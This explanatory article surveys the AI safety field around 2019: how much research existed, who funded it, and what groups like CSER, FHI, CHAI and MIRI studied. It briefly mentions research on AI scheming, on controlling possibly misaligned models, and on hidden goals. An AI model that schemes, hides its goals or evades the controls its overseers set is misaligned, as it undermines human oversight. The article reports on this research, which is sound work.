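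One of Leech's critics agreed with much of his argument. The critic accepted that the self-described AI safety field was small even compared with a single academic subfield, that capabilities, short-term safety and long-term safety overlap to some extent, and that AI safety was literally less neglected than the usual figures suggested. The critic also expected people outside effective altruism to do much more of the work in future, though perhaps in companies rather than universities. Leech did not think his estimate changed the priority of AI safety, since the field would still be tiny compared with the investment in capabilities.

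The critics doubted that the overlap should affect anyone's choice of cause. Benjamin Todd noted that most problems get help from research in neighbouring fields, so AI safety falls in the ranking only if it gets more of this help than other causes do. He expected the effect to be larger for problems that look very small, so AI safety might look less neglected relative to climate change, but not relative to global priorities research, which is equally small. Another commenter said nobody would call animal welfare well funded just because universities employ many people who study animals. Leech answered that the absolute amount of research also matters, because people planning their own research need to know whether thousands of others are about to join them.

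### Thousands of papers under a broad definition

Leech had estimated numbers of people. Later projects counted publications, which are easier to find, although a count doesn't measure their usefulness. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) is a data project at CSET, the Georgetown centre whose launch grant makes up much of the $40 million estimate for 2019. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* gives about 30,000 AI safety articles for 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. The yearly number grew by 315% over the period, so if growth was steady, about 4,000 of the articles date from 2019. An annual review that Leech used, covering the self-described field, found about 50 paper-sized pieces of work for that year.

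The total is large because ETO defines AI safety broadly. Its *How we define AI safety* includes research on whether AI systems do their intended job, with few harmful side effects, under real conditions. ETO assumes that nobody intends a driverless car to kill people or a credit-scoring program to discriminate illegally by race, so research on preventing either counts, as does work on adversarial inputs, explainability, testing, and alignment with human values.

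This definition excludes some work that the narrow estimates include. ETO normally leaves out research agendas, most public policy and indirect effects, such as AI destabilising certain kinds of government. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* might not qualify, because it mostly sets out questions for future research, and many papers on long-run strategy would not. The 30,000 articles therefore include work from neighbouring fields but not all of the narrow field.

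ETO staff could not read hundreds of thousands of articles, so they trained a classifier. According to ETO's *Documentation*, they first labelled 2,806 articles by hand from titles and abstracts. They then wrote 83 rules, mostly based on keywords and similar patterns, used them to label many more articles provisionally, and trained a statistical model on those labels. When other researchers independently relabelled 256 of the articles using the same written definition, their labels matched the originals 75% of the time.

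In testing, about 73% of the articles that the classifier marked as safety really were, and it found about 80% of the safety articles. At those rates, about 22,000 of the 30,000 would be correct, and adding the missed articles brings the total to about 27,500, so the errors nearly cancel. The real error may be larger, because ETO chose its hand-labelled articles partly from conferences and workshops relevant to safety. In AI research as a whole, where perhaps one article in 50 qualifies, the classifier would probably produce more false positives for each correct result. Some of its rules also used the year of publication, which might account for a little of the growth in the figures.

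ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* later counted about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, with growth of 312% and an especially big jump in 2023. Their share of AI research stayed at about 2% because the whole field was growing too.

### Nine papers in 2019

A much narrower count covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. For *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers that the conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. It put each paper into one of four classes. The first was AI safety, in the sense of risks from frontier systems and misalignment. Truthfulness, reliability and explainability formed a separate class, as did ethics and fairness, and the rest went under general capabilities. Only papers in the first class count as safety papers:

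| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The rise since 2023 is far too steep to come from a few mistakes, but a few mistakes could account for most of the nine safety papers counted in 2019. If the language model had wrongly marked just 0.3% of the other papers as safety, that would have produced eight of the nine. It could also have missed papers from that year, since it was given only titles and abstracts and the boundaries between the classes are vague. Several of the subjects it used to sort the safety papers, such as scheming and tests for dangerous capabilities, hardly existed at these conferences in the early years. The study publishes the model's reasoning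 for every paper, so readers can check individual decisions, but it does not report how often the model's labels matched those of human judges.

Conference papers were also a poor guide to the self-described field in 2019. A second pass through the full texts found that five of the nine papers had authors, programmes or funders from a list of safety organisations. The annual review had found about 50 pieces of work by the field that year, so roughly nine-tenths of its output must have appeared elsewhere or been put in another class. Much of the field's writing came out as reports, preprints and blog posts.

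ETO's total for 2019, about 4,000 papers, is more than 400 times this count of nine, because ETO used a broader definition and searched more papers. If 2% of the papers at the three conferences had met ETO's definition, as in AI research generally, there would have been 54. The broader definition would then account for a factor of six, and searching all AI research instead of three conferences would account for a factor of about 74. The definition may matter more than this, because robustness and explainability were probably more common topics at machine-learning conferences than in AI research as a whole.

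A study can also find a high share of safety research because it covers a selective set of papers. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) classed 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI, or 12%, as work on safety and reliability. The papers came from five large companies and six American universities and dated from January 2020 to March 2025. This set excludes nearly all the AI research in ETO's total and leaves out older kinds of AI, so the 12% is no evidence that ETO's 2% is too low.

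### Who writes the newer papers

The conference study bears on Leech's forecast that universities would take on more of the work. Of the 999 safety papers in 2026, 954 had full text available. Of those, 150 had a link to a listed organisation or funder, up from five in 2019, and 804 did not, up from four. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* says that the listed organisations' share is "slightly shrinking", which seems too mild. The share was over half in 2019, though that means little with only nine papers, and about a third across 2020 to 2025, before it fell to 16% in 2026.

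The 150 is a minimum, since the search covered only the first page and the beginning of the acknowledgements. By the study's own estimate, it missed about 10% of the links, which is too few to change the conclusion. The list is also fairly broad, and includes DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the academic institute Mila, and fellowship programmes for new researchers. Most of the remaining 804 papers therefore probably came from people with no formal tie to the self-described field. This supports a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, in which the researcher behind the 2022 headcount suspected that academic safety work had grown faster than the newer organisations linked to effective altruism.

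Shlegeris's objection still applies to these papers. Across all years, 657 of the 2,328 safety papers were on interpretability and 457 on training models to behave as intended. Only 27 were on agent foundations, the kind of theory that MIRI pursued, and nine on control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is misaligned. Academics seem to have joined mainly where they can run experiments on existing models, although a count of conference papers would exaggerate this by missing work published elsewhere. The researchers did not score the papers for relevance to existential risk because they found that language models judged this poorly and that people sometimes disagreed.

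## Who gave the money and how they chose

The self-described AI safety field depended on a few private fortunes, most of them from technology. The donors usually left the choice of projects to small groups of advisers, who often already knew the applicants. Academics in neighbouring fields could apply to ordinary research funders, such as the US federal government, which pays for about 40% of the country's basic research.

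### Open Philanthropy

The largest fortune belonged to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna. According to Inside Philanthropy's *How Effective is Effective Altruism?*, the couple started Good Ventures in 2011 with the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and Tuna then ran it full time. Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky had founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator, in 2007 after working at a hedge fund. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, and separated from GiveWell in 2017. By 2019 Open Philanthropy's staff were advising Moskovitz and Tuna on how to give away more than $15 billion.

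Open Philanthropy looked for AI governance work that might improve the outcome of "transformative AI", meaning software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* explained that the people doing the work didn't need to share this concern. This helps explain why CSET could receive by far the largest award of 2019 despite its near-term focus.

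The grant databases of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, together with their pages on single grants, give at least seven awards for AI that year:

| Recipient | Award | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| CSET at Georgetown | $55,000,000 | Launching the think tank |
| MIRI | $2,652,500 | General support |
| Doctoral students | $2,325,000 | Fellowships |
| University of California, Berkeley | $1,111,000 | AI safety research |
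| Ought | $1,000,000 | General support |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | $705,000 | Work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | $200,000 | Graduate and postdoctoral research |

The seven awards total $63 million, of which CSET received 87%. *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* shows that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had already counted the CSET grant in its review of 2018. Excluding that grant, AI received about $8 million of the more than $200 million that Open Philanthropy recommended in 2019, or no more than 4%.

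For most grants, one staff member, the grant investigator, studied the case and recommended an amount. Luke Muehlhauser was the investigator for Open Philanthropy's funding of CSET, and Daniel Dewey was the investigator for the students in its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019).

Open Philanthropy found this procedure hard to apply to its largest recipients in effective altruism. It admitted in *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019) that it struggled to judge the right size for each grant, and thought it provided too little oversight given how much of these organisations' money came from it. It therefore set up a small committee of staff and trusted outside advisers. The members read material from the organisations, met to discuss it, and each voted on how to divide a fixed budget, with the option of saving some for later. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes, so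 an organisation could get money even if most members voted to give it nothing. If one member out of five voted to give it $1 million and the others nothing, it would get $200,000.

The committee decided MIRI's grant in its first round. MIRI (2019) announced the grant in April 2019 as $2,112,500 over two years. Another $540,000 in November raised it to $2,652,500, the total in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019). MIRI was also still receiving $1.25 million a year from its 2017 grant. Before the November addition, MIRI expected about $2.31 million from Open Philanthropy in 2019, up from $1.4 million in 2018. The expected $2.31 million was equal to 38% of what MIRI spent in 2019.

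When MIRI made the announcement, it could count on only $1.06 million from Open Philanthropy for 2020. Open Philanthropy announced in 2020 that the committee had since awarded MIRI $7,703,750, more than MIRI had planned to spend that year. An organization that doesn't know whether its largest donor will give it $1 million or $7 million will find it hard to decide how many researchers to hire.

Ought went through both procedures within a few months. Dewey investigated the two-year, $1 million grant described in Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2019)* (2019). Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* (2020) describes the next grant, which the committee set at $1,593,333. Good Ventures recorded $1,333,333 of that grant. The other $260,000 may have come from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had recently begun working with Open Philanthropy.

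### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, at first gave through BERI, which Andrew Critch had founded. In the year to November 2019, BERI granted $1.6 million, mainly to large organisations working on existential risk. In mid-2019, it handed its grantmaking to the new Survival and Flourishing Fund, along with about $2 million from Tallinn, and BERI's board members became the fund's advisers. BERI went back to helping university groups with tasks such as hiring engineers, and received $705,000 from Open Philanthropy for its work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

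The fund's first round gave $880,000 to six organisations. The largest grants were $280,000 to 80,000 Hours and $260,000 to LessWrong, an online forum. FLI received $130,000 and CSER $40,000. A second round, based on written applications, supported 28 recipients. Many worked on AI, but the largest grant, $300,000, went to the Longevity Research Institute.

The fund asks each evaluator how much good each additional amount of money would do at each applicant. The value normally falls as an applicant's needs are met. To combine these judgements, a computer simulates the evaluators taking turns to spend. On each turn, the next sum goes to the applicant where that evaluator thinks it would do the most good, given what the applicant has already received from all the evaluators.

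Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, have $300,000 to give to three projects in steps of $50,000. The numbers below are invented, and the method is slightly simplified:

| Evaluator and project | Value of first $50,000 | Value of second $50,000 | Value of third $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, project X | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Ana, project Y | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Ana, project Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, project X | 9 | 5 | 2 |
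| Ben, project Y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben, project Z | 7 | 6 | 3 |

Ana goes first and chooses X. Ben also likes X best, but Ana has already paid its first $50,000 and he values the second at only 5, so he chooses Z. Ana then gives X its second $50,000, and Ben gives Z its second. On the last two turns, Ana chooses Y and Ben chooses Z again. X ends up with $100,000, Y with $50,000 and Z with $150,000.

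Half the money goes to a project that Ana thinks is worthless. The method deliberately favours projects that at least one evaluator is enthusiastic about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. But it also gives evaluators a reason to understate how much they like a shared favourite. If Ana had claimed that the first two steps of X were worth only 5 and 4.5, Ben would have paid for the first step and each project would have received $100,000, a result worth 28 instead of 24 by Ana's true values. Such tactics are harder when evaluators discuss their ratings, and a donor who notices an evaluator using them can give that evaluator less to spend.

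### The Long-Term Future Fund

CEA set up the Long-Term Future Fund in 2017 to pool gifts from individuals. At first it had a single manager, who already had access to Open Philanthropy's much larger budget. He made few grants, and they went to large organisations that donors could have assessed themselves. By 2019, the fund had four unpaid managers: Matt Wage, Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka and Alex Zhu. They published their reasons for each grant, and Habryka's explanations were especially long and frank.

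The fund's managers recommended a little under $1.5 million in their first two rounds of 2019, and a third round added about $400,000. Much of the money went to individuals for research or study, and some went to events and online platforms. Over a quarter went to established organisations, with the largest amount, $300,000, going to the Center for Applied Rationality. One donor objected that funding established organisations defeated the fund's purpose, since contributors wanted access to small projects they could not find themselves. Another estimated that 73% of the money did go to such projects.

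CEA had to approve every grant, which protected the fund's donors, and it rejected a few. For example, it refused half of the $300,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality. A private donor then paid that half, and private donors also funded the other projects that CEA rejected.

### Smaller donors and academic funders

FLI had chosen the recipients of Elon Musk's money by open competition, which was closer to ordinary academic practice than Open Philanthropy's use of a committee. Most of FLI's three-year grants from 2015 had run out by 2019. That year, FLI itself received a grant from Tallinn's fund.

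Some gifts were small but covered most of a recipient's costs. At the end of 2018, Gordon Irlam, a private donor, gave the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) $250,000 for its work on AI, enough to cover its whole budget for 2019. He gave the same amount a year later. He argued that technical recommendations for making AGI safe matter only if people follow them, and that getting people to follow them is a social and political problem.

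Established foundations also gave money. The Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, committed £10 million over ten years to the Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. The Hewlett Foundation, a large American grantmaker, contributed to CSET. Both centres worked mainly on near-term questions. Open Philanthropy also supported near-term work, giving $1.5 million in 2017 for an AI policy group at UCLA's law school. Foundations outside effective altruism appear to have funded little research aimed directly at existential risk.

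### The largest funder's share

How much of the private money came from Open Philanthropy depends mainly on how the CSET grant is counted. The other donors with usable figures are BERI ($1.6 million), the Survival and Flourishing Fund (about $2 million), the Long-Term Future Fund ($1.9 million) and Irlam ($250,000). Together they come to about $5.8 million, if the $2 million was in addition to BERI's own grants:

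| Treatment of the CSET grant | Open Philanthropy | Other donors | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full award | $63.0 million | $5.8 million | 92% |
| One year's share | $19.0 million | $5.8 million | 77% |
| Left out | $8.0 million | $5.8 million | 58% |

The $5.8 million includes some grants unrelated to AI, which makes Open Philanthropy's share look too low. It also leaves out donors who gave directly and did not publish the amounts, which makes the share look too high. Todd's figures for 80,000 Hours provide a separate check. He guessed that other donors gave $30 million a year, a quarter of his total for long-term causes and for building the effective altruism movement, which leaves Open Philanthropy with 75%. About three-quarters therefore seems a fair estimate of its share of AI safety funding in 2019.

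Open Philanthropy also influenced where other people gave and worked. In 2019 it awarded $4,795,803 to 80,000 Hours, which advised people to work on AI safety, and $2,756,250 to CEA, which approved the Long-Term Future Fund's grants. Together they came to almost as much as all its AI grants to recipients other than CSET.

### What critics objected to

A field that gets three-quarters of its money from one donor is exposed to that donor's mistakes and changes of mind. Open Philanthropy reduced this risk somewhat by paying only 50% or 60% of what some charities needed. Critics objected that this worked like a matching scheme, in which a large donor's gift depends on what others give. GiveWell had criticised such schemes in 2011. The critics argued that the practice made charities spend money on fundraising and other donors spend time on research, and at worst left good projects without funds.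 But a charity with several substantial donors can survive the loss of one, which may justify the extra fundraising.

That defence works best if the other donors decide for themselves, but many seem to have relied on Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy noted that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated organisations. If small donors gave because the largest donor did, the limit spread the cost but added little independent judgement.

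Another common complaint was that funders favoured people they knew. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave CEA $5 million for a fund that Carl Shulman would distribute at his discretion. Shulman, a research associate at FHI, already advised Open Philanthropy, which believed from that work that he could find outstanding grants it would miss. Open Philanthropy described its committee as "a small set of close-in people". One donor who reviewed the field's research each year thought that many funders in the San Francisco Bay Area gave too little weight to results and looked instead for someone brilliant who understood the problem. He worried that this rewarded skilled talkers and friends of the funders.

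Personal knowledge is useful when there is no record to examine. The same donor accepted that people who know the founders well should fund new organisations, and that the wider public should give later, once there are results to judge. Open Philanthropy called its approach "hits-based", meaning that it would accept many failures for a few great successes. That approach justifies a bet on an unknown researcher better than it justifies repeated grants to an organisation like MIRI, which was nearly 20 years old. The Long-Term Future Fund had a smaller version of the problem. Its managers proposed one grant again after readers had harshly criticised it, and CEA rejected it on its merits. The grant was only about 1.3% of the money they recommended.

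Apart from the money for CSET and the doctoral students, all of Open Philanthropy's 2019 AI grants in the table above, about $5.7 million, went to Berkeley or San Francisco. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019) is the smallest of these and added to support that began with the centre's launch in 2016. Critics pointed out that the area is extremely expensive and suspected that funders there overlooked good work elsewhere. The concentration also has an innocent explanation, since MIRI, OpenAI and Russell's group were already in the area, and a funder looking for experienced researchers would have found many of them there. It still put new groups elsewhere at a disadvantage, because a funder's staff were less likely to meet them.

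With so few people in the field, conflicts of interest were common. When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Readers could take these ties into account, but they still had no independent judgement of the grant. The committee was partly a response to this problem. Averaging several votes reduced the effect of any one member's friendships, but did little about ties that most members shared. MIRI staff also reviewed the public page about their own 2019 grant before it appeared, which is a sensible way to catch errors but makes the page less useful as an independent assessment.

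Secrecy also made it hard for donors to judge research. In late 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. There was a case for this, because some safety research could also help people build dangerous systems. If donors refuse to pay for unpublished work, they reward researchers for releasing results that might be better kept private. But outsiders can't tell a group with valuable secrets from one that has found nothing, and talented people have spent years in isolation on ideas that failed.

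One solution would be for large donors to read the unpublished work and vouch for it. When Open Philanthropy announced the 2019 grant, a few months after MIRI changed its policy, it cited its earlier assessments and the committee's votes but did not comment on any unpublished results. Smaller donors had even less information. One longtime donor stopped giving in 2019 because of the secrecy and because MIRI's budget was already large.

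### The funders since 2019

In February 2022, Open Philanthropy closed the committee and passed its work to two teams, one of which covers global catastrophic risks. The organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, partly to reflect its work with donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. It was still the largest funder in 2024, with 57% of the main funders' AI safety grants, close to its 58% in 2019 excluding CSET. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders*, an automatically compiled and unverified page, gives a similar figure, about 55%.

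Some of the other funders also get money from Open Philanthropy, which supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the fund $3.1 million, and the fund made grants of $6.67 million. The fund still helps people whom a large donor might never consider. Its median AI safety grant is about $25,000, compared with $100,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $257,000 at Open Philanthropy.

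The Survival and Flourishing Fund became the second-largest funder. It gave about $30 million for AI safety in 2023 but less than half as much in 2024, so recipients of Tallinn's money also have to plan for large changes from year to year. Longterm Wiki puts the fund's total giving since 2019, across all causes, at $141 million. Tallinn was also the main donor behind Lightspeed Grants, which began in 2022 with a first round of about $5 million.

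FLI became wealthy when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it digital coins nominally worth about $600 million. The coins were probably worth much less in cash, because selling so many at once would have lowered the price. FLI now supports doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers through fellowships named after Buterin, though its 2024 grant programmes totalled only about $5 million.

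The FTX Future Fund, which also relied on cryptocurrency wealth, showed the risk to a field of depending on one fortune. It opened in February 2022 with money from the FTX exchange and its founders, and had given about $32 million for AI safety by August. FTX went bankrupt in November. Recipients had to return many of the donations made after 11 August, and the fund, which had briefly rivalled Open Philanthropy in AI safety, collapsed within a year of opening.

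Companies and governments began to fund outside research on AI safety in this narrow sense in 2023. In October, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a $10 million fund through their joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, mainly to develop ways of testing models. In December, OpenAI offered $10 million of its own to university groups, charities and individual researchers. Eligible topics included interpretability and "weak-to-strong generalisation", or how a weaker system can supervise a stronger one. The US National Science Foundation set aside $20 million over two years for work on safe learning systems, though $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy.

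These three programmes supplied about a fifth of the 2024 total. The rest came from private donors, and Open Philanthropy's share of it was 72%, almost the same as in 2019. In July 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers, with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among its backers. Company money can be awkward for the researchers who take it, because some of them study models that the same companies sell, but without it they would depend more on Moskovitz and Tuna.

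## The university centres and charities that did the research

In 2019, private donors supported a few university centres and independent charities whose work had little in common. Some were trying to teach machines what people want, and one worked mostly on mathematical theory. Others advised governments on AI and other subjects.

| Organisation | Place | Type | 2019 budget | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
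| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | Cambridge, England | University centre | £801,000 (2018–19) | How can people reduce the risk of extinction or collapse, whatever the cause? |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Cambridge, England | University centre | About £1 million | How will AI affect society, now and later? |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | Oxford | University institute | — | What will decide humanity's long-run prospects? |
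| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | Berkeley | University centre | $2.0 million | How can a machine learn what people want? |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Berkeley | Charity | $6.0 million | What theory of agents does safe AI need? |
| Ought | San Francisco | Charity | $1.0 million | Can people check hard work by breaking it into parts? |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Washington | University think tank | About $11 million | What does new technology mean for security? |
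| AI Impacts | Berkeley | Project hosted by MIRI | $0.3 million | When and how might AI reach human level? |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) | No single base | Charity | $0.25 million | How can policy reduce catastrophic risks? |

The figures for the Leverhulme Centre and CSET are yearly shares of a ten-year grant and a five-year grant, respectively. FHI has no figure because it did not reply when a donor asked about its funding needs.

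### CSER and the study of many risks at once

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the donor Jaan Tallinn set up CSER in 2012. According to the University of Cambridge's page for possible donors, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, they were convinced that threats to the whole species needed much more scientific study. For its first few years the centre had little money for research. Its early sponsors paid for workshops, lectures and help with grant applications. The European Research Council ranked CSER's funding bid, "A New Science of Existential Risk", highly but rejected it in the final round. The centre made its first hire in 2015.

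By 2019 CSER was stable but still small. It spent £789,000 in the 2017–18 academic year and £801,000 in 2018–19, and planned to spend £1.1 million in 2019–20. CSER's *Fundraising Success* announced a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, described the centre's change from a "start-up" to an established part of the university, and thanked ten donors by name. Two of these, BERI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, distributed money from Tallinn, one of CSER's founders. Others, such as the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment and the Templeton World Charity Foundation, had no particular interest in AI. Few other groups in the field had such a broad mix of donors.

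CSER worked on biological risks, the global environment, AI, and the management of dangerous technologies in general. It did not say how much of its work concerned AI, but a rough count is possible:

- Between September 2019 and February 2020, CSER published six peer-reviewed papers and six policy reports. Two of the 12 were plainly about AI, and a third, on privacy and personalised targeting, was partly about it.
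- One donor's review of the year's research listed 11 pieces led by CSER staff, of which three were about AI.
- CSER held ten expert workshops between April and September 2019, and about four of them dealt with AI.

AI therefore accounted for between a sixth and two-fifths of CSER's work, or roughly £130,000 to £320,000 of its 2018–19 budget. The publication counts probably understate AI's share, because CSER's AI researchers often wrote with colleagues at the Leverhulme Centre. Even using the higher figure would hardly change the total for the field's spending.

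The centre also spent considerable time advising governments. CSER's *Six Month Report* (2019) describes a response by Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin to the draft ethics guidelines of the European Union's expert group on AI. They drew attention to the recommendations of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier report on how people might misuse the technology. CSER believed their response had influenced the final guidelines but did not name any passage that changed. There is firmer evidence that the United Nations paid attention. A UN panel on digital cooperation received more than 150 submissions and picked five to highlight at an online meeting, including one by CSER and FHI researchers on the international governance of AI.

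Most of CSER's advice to the British Parliament was about biosecurity. Its executive director, Catherine Rhodes, contributed to three submissions to a parliamentary inquiry on infectious diseases and biological weapons. Cambridge students mentored by CSER had set up a parliamentary group for future generations. More than a year before COVID-19, the group held an event on whether Britain was ready for a pandemic. AI came up less often, though the group held a meeting on drone swarms, and CSER's staff advised the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the government's advisory body on AI. According to CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Newsletter June*, its researchers later argued for keeping a proposal to require that independent centres test high-risk AI systems.

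The donor who reviewed the field's research each year worried that CSER covered too wide a range of topics to be effective. In a little over a year, its researchers published on climate diplomacy, the coinage of the Roman Empire, and whether it is unfair that some people are born to badly off parents. One paper proposed a new way of feeding livestock without soya. The donor doubted that this had much to do with any likely catastrophe, since a shortage of soya would give companies a strong reason to find a substitute.

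The way CSER raised money may partly explain its range of subjects, since a centre that raises money for each post separately will take some of its subjects from its donors. In mid-2019 it was filling three research posts, none specifically about AI. The Grantham Foundation paid for one on population and the environment, Templeton was the main funder of one on responsible innovation, and the Isaac Newton Trust paid for one on global justice.

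Studying several risks together may also help, because some dangers fall between two fields and a specialist in either could miss them. For example, Avin and the political scientist S. M. Amadae wrote about machine learning in and around nuclear weapons systems. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* describes a three-year CSER project, begun in December 2019, to find out whether an integrated science of such risks could help protect humanity's future.

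Different risks can also share methods. CSER's researchers reviewed how people estimate the probability of existential catastrophes, and found that writers on the subject often repeated numbers from poorly applied methods when better ones existed. They also built a bibliography for the field. In its first ten months, 51 people screened 10,001 abstracts by hand, and a machine-learning model helped to find further papers. GCRI compared AI with biotechnology, nuclear weapons, climate change and asteroids to learn from how experts had reached agreement and how people had dealt with vested interests.

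These are good reasons to work on shared methods and combined risks, but they do little to justify papers on the ethics of luck. A donor who cared only about AI had a more practical problem, because most of an unrestricted gift to CSER would have paid for other work.

### The Future of Humanity Institute and the Leverhulme Centre

FHI also studied several risks, including engineered pathogens, but AI was a larger part of its work. Its most ambitious AI publication of 2019 was Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, which questioned the usual picture of a single AGI pursuing a goal of its own. Drexler expected people to build many separate AI services, each for a limited task. Together the services could do anything an AGI could, including AI research. New services would help people develop better ones, so AI could keep improving without any one system redesigning itself. If somebody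 later built an AGI, people could use the services to help control it.

Critics replied that a single system trained on a whole task would eventually outperform a collection of parts. There was some support for this in machine learning, where general methods had often beaten designs with more structure built in by hand. Drexler's defenders compared the criticism to an old fear that firms under capitalism would keep growing until they were too large, which they thought had not come true. Drexler's argument, if correct, made the traditional scenario less likely, but a world full of interacting services could still have dangers of its own.

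FHI also did technical research. Ryan Carey studied "quantilisation", a way to stop a system from pursuing an imperfect goal too far. The system starts with the actions a person might take, ranks them by how well they meet the goal it has been given, and picks at random from, say, the top 10%. No action can become more than ten times as likely as it was for the person. If the person would do something disastrous once in 10,000 tries, the system will do it at most once in 1,000. A system that always took the top-ranked action might cause the disaster every time. Carey also proved further results and tested the method. It usually improved performance on the true goal, but sometimes did worse than imitating the person.

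The Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of FHI, studied the politics of AI. For one of its 2019 reports, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed the American public, who rated almost every possible problem with AI as about equally important. This probably reflects a lack of thought about AI more than people's priorities. In another report, Peter Cihon proposed adding safety requirements to the international standards that engineers already follow. However, standards usually make existing good practice compulsory, and nobody yet knew what good practice for AGI would be.

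The Leverhulme Centre worked mostly on near-term issues. It was a collaboration between Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College and Berkeley, according to a BBVA OpenMind profile of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped develop it. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-directed CSER. In a 2019 paper, he and Stephen Cave, the Leverhulme Centre's head, called the division between near-term and long-term concerns about AI a mistake. They argued that solving today's problems can help with later ones, and that long-term problems eventually become immediate.

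One objection was that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had overstated the connection between near-term and long-term issues by counting unemployment and driverless cars as long-term, when many people already regard them as near-term. The paper did less to show that work on present systems helps to prevent an existential catastrophe, the link that mattered to most private donors. It may have been more useful as an attempt to get two groups of researchers to cooperate.

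### What a robot can learn from an unbroken vase

CHAI's researchers also wanted machines to learn what people want. One of their papers, *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), points out that a robot usually starts work in surroundings that people have already arranged to suit themselves, so those surroundings are evidence of what people want. If a fragile vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been taking care not to knock it over, and the robot can learn this without a demonstration or an instruction.

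Suppose Alice has been walking around the room, and the robot starts with a 50% probability that she cares about the vase. Her shortest route goes right through it, so let's say, with invented numbers, that the vase would survive 99% of the time if she cared and 20% of the time if she didn't. Seeing it intact raises the robot's probability that she cares to 83%. If the vase were in a far corner, it would survive 99% of the time if she cared and 98% of the time if she didn't, so seeing it intact would leave the probability at about 50%.

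The actual method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), applies this reasoning to everything in the room at once. It looks for the preferences that best explain the scene:

**probability of the scene, given Alice's preferences = the sum of the probabilities of every past that ends in that scene, given those preferences**

The method assumes that Alice nearly always chooses the best action when the choice matters to her and acts almost at random when it hardly matters. The robot then adds the preferences it infers to its instructions and plans accordingly.

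Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with three other methods in small simulated worlds. Under the first, the robot only followed its instructions. Under the second, it avoided any change to what it first saw, and under the third, it avoided changes that would make other states of the world unreachable.

| Test | Instructions only | Avoid change | Keep options open | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the robot's way | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
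| Toy train moving on a track | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Picking apples without instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Batteries, full instructions | Passes | Partly | Partly | Passes |
| Batteries, incomplete instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

In the train test, the robot that avoided change immediately broke the train to keep it from moving. In the apple test, RLSP inferred from apples in a basket that it should pick more. In the battery tests, the robot had to use up a battery to keep the train running. RLSP succeeded, but for a partly mistaken reason, because it could not tell whether Alice wanted a working train or disliked batteries and so inferred both. In the last test, the RLSP robot walked through a vase that Alice had never had reason to go near.

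These worlds were very simple, and the researchers gave RLSP an exact model of how each one worked and a list of features to consider. They acknowledged that these assumptions were unrealistic. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) ran a later version, Deep RLSP, on the same tests. Deep RLSP again protected the nearby vase and kept collecting apples. The paper kept the distant vase as an example of what the method cannot learn.

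### MIRI's theory of hidden goals, and its secrecy

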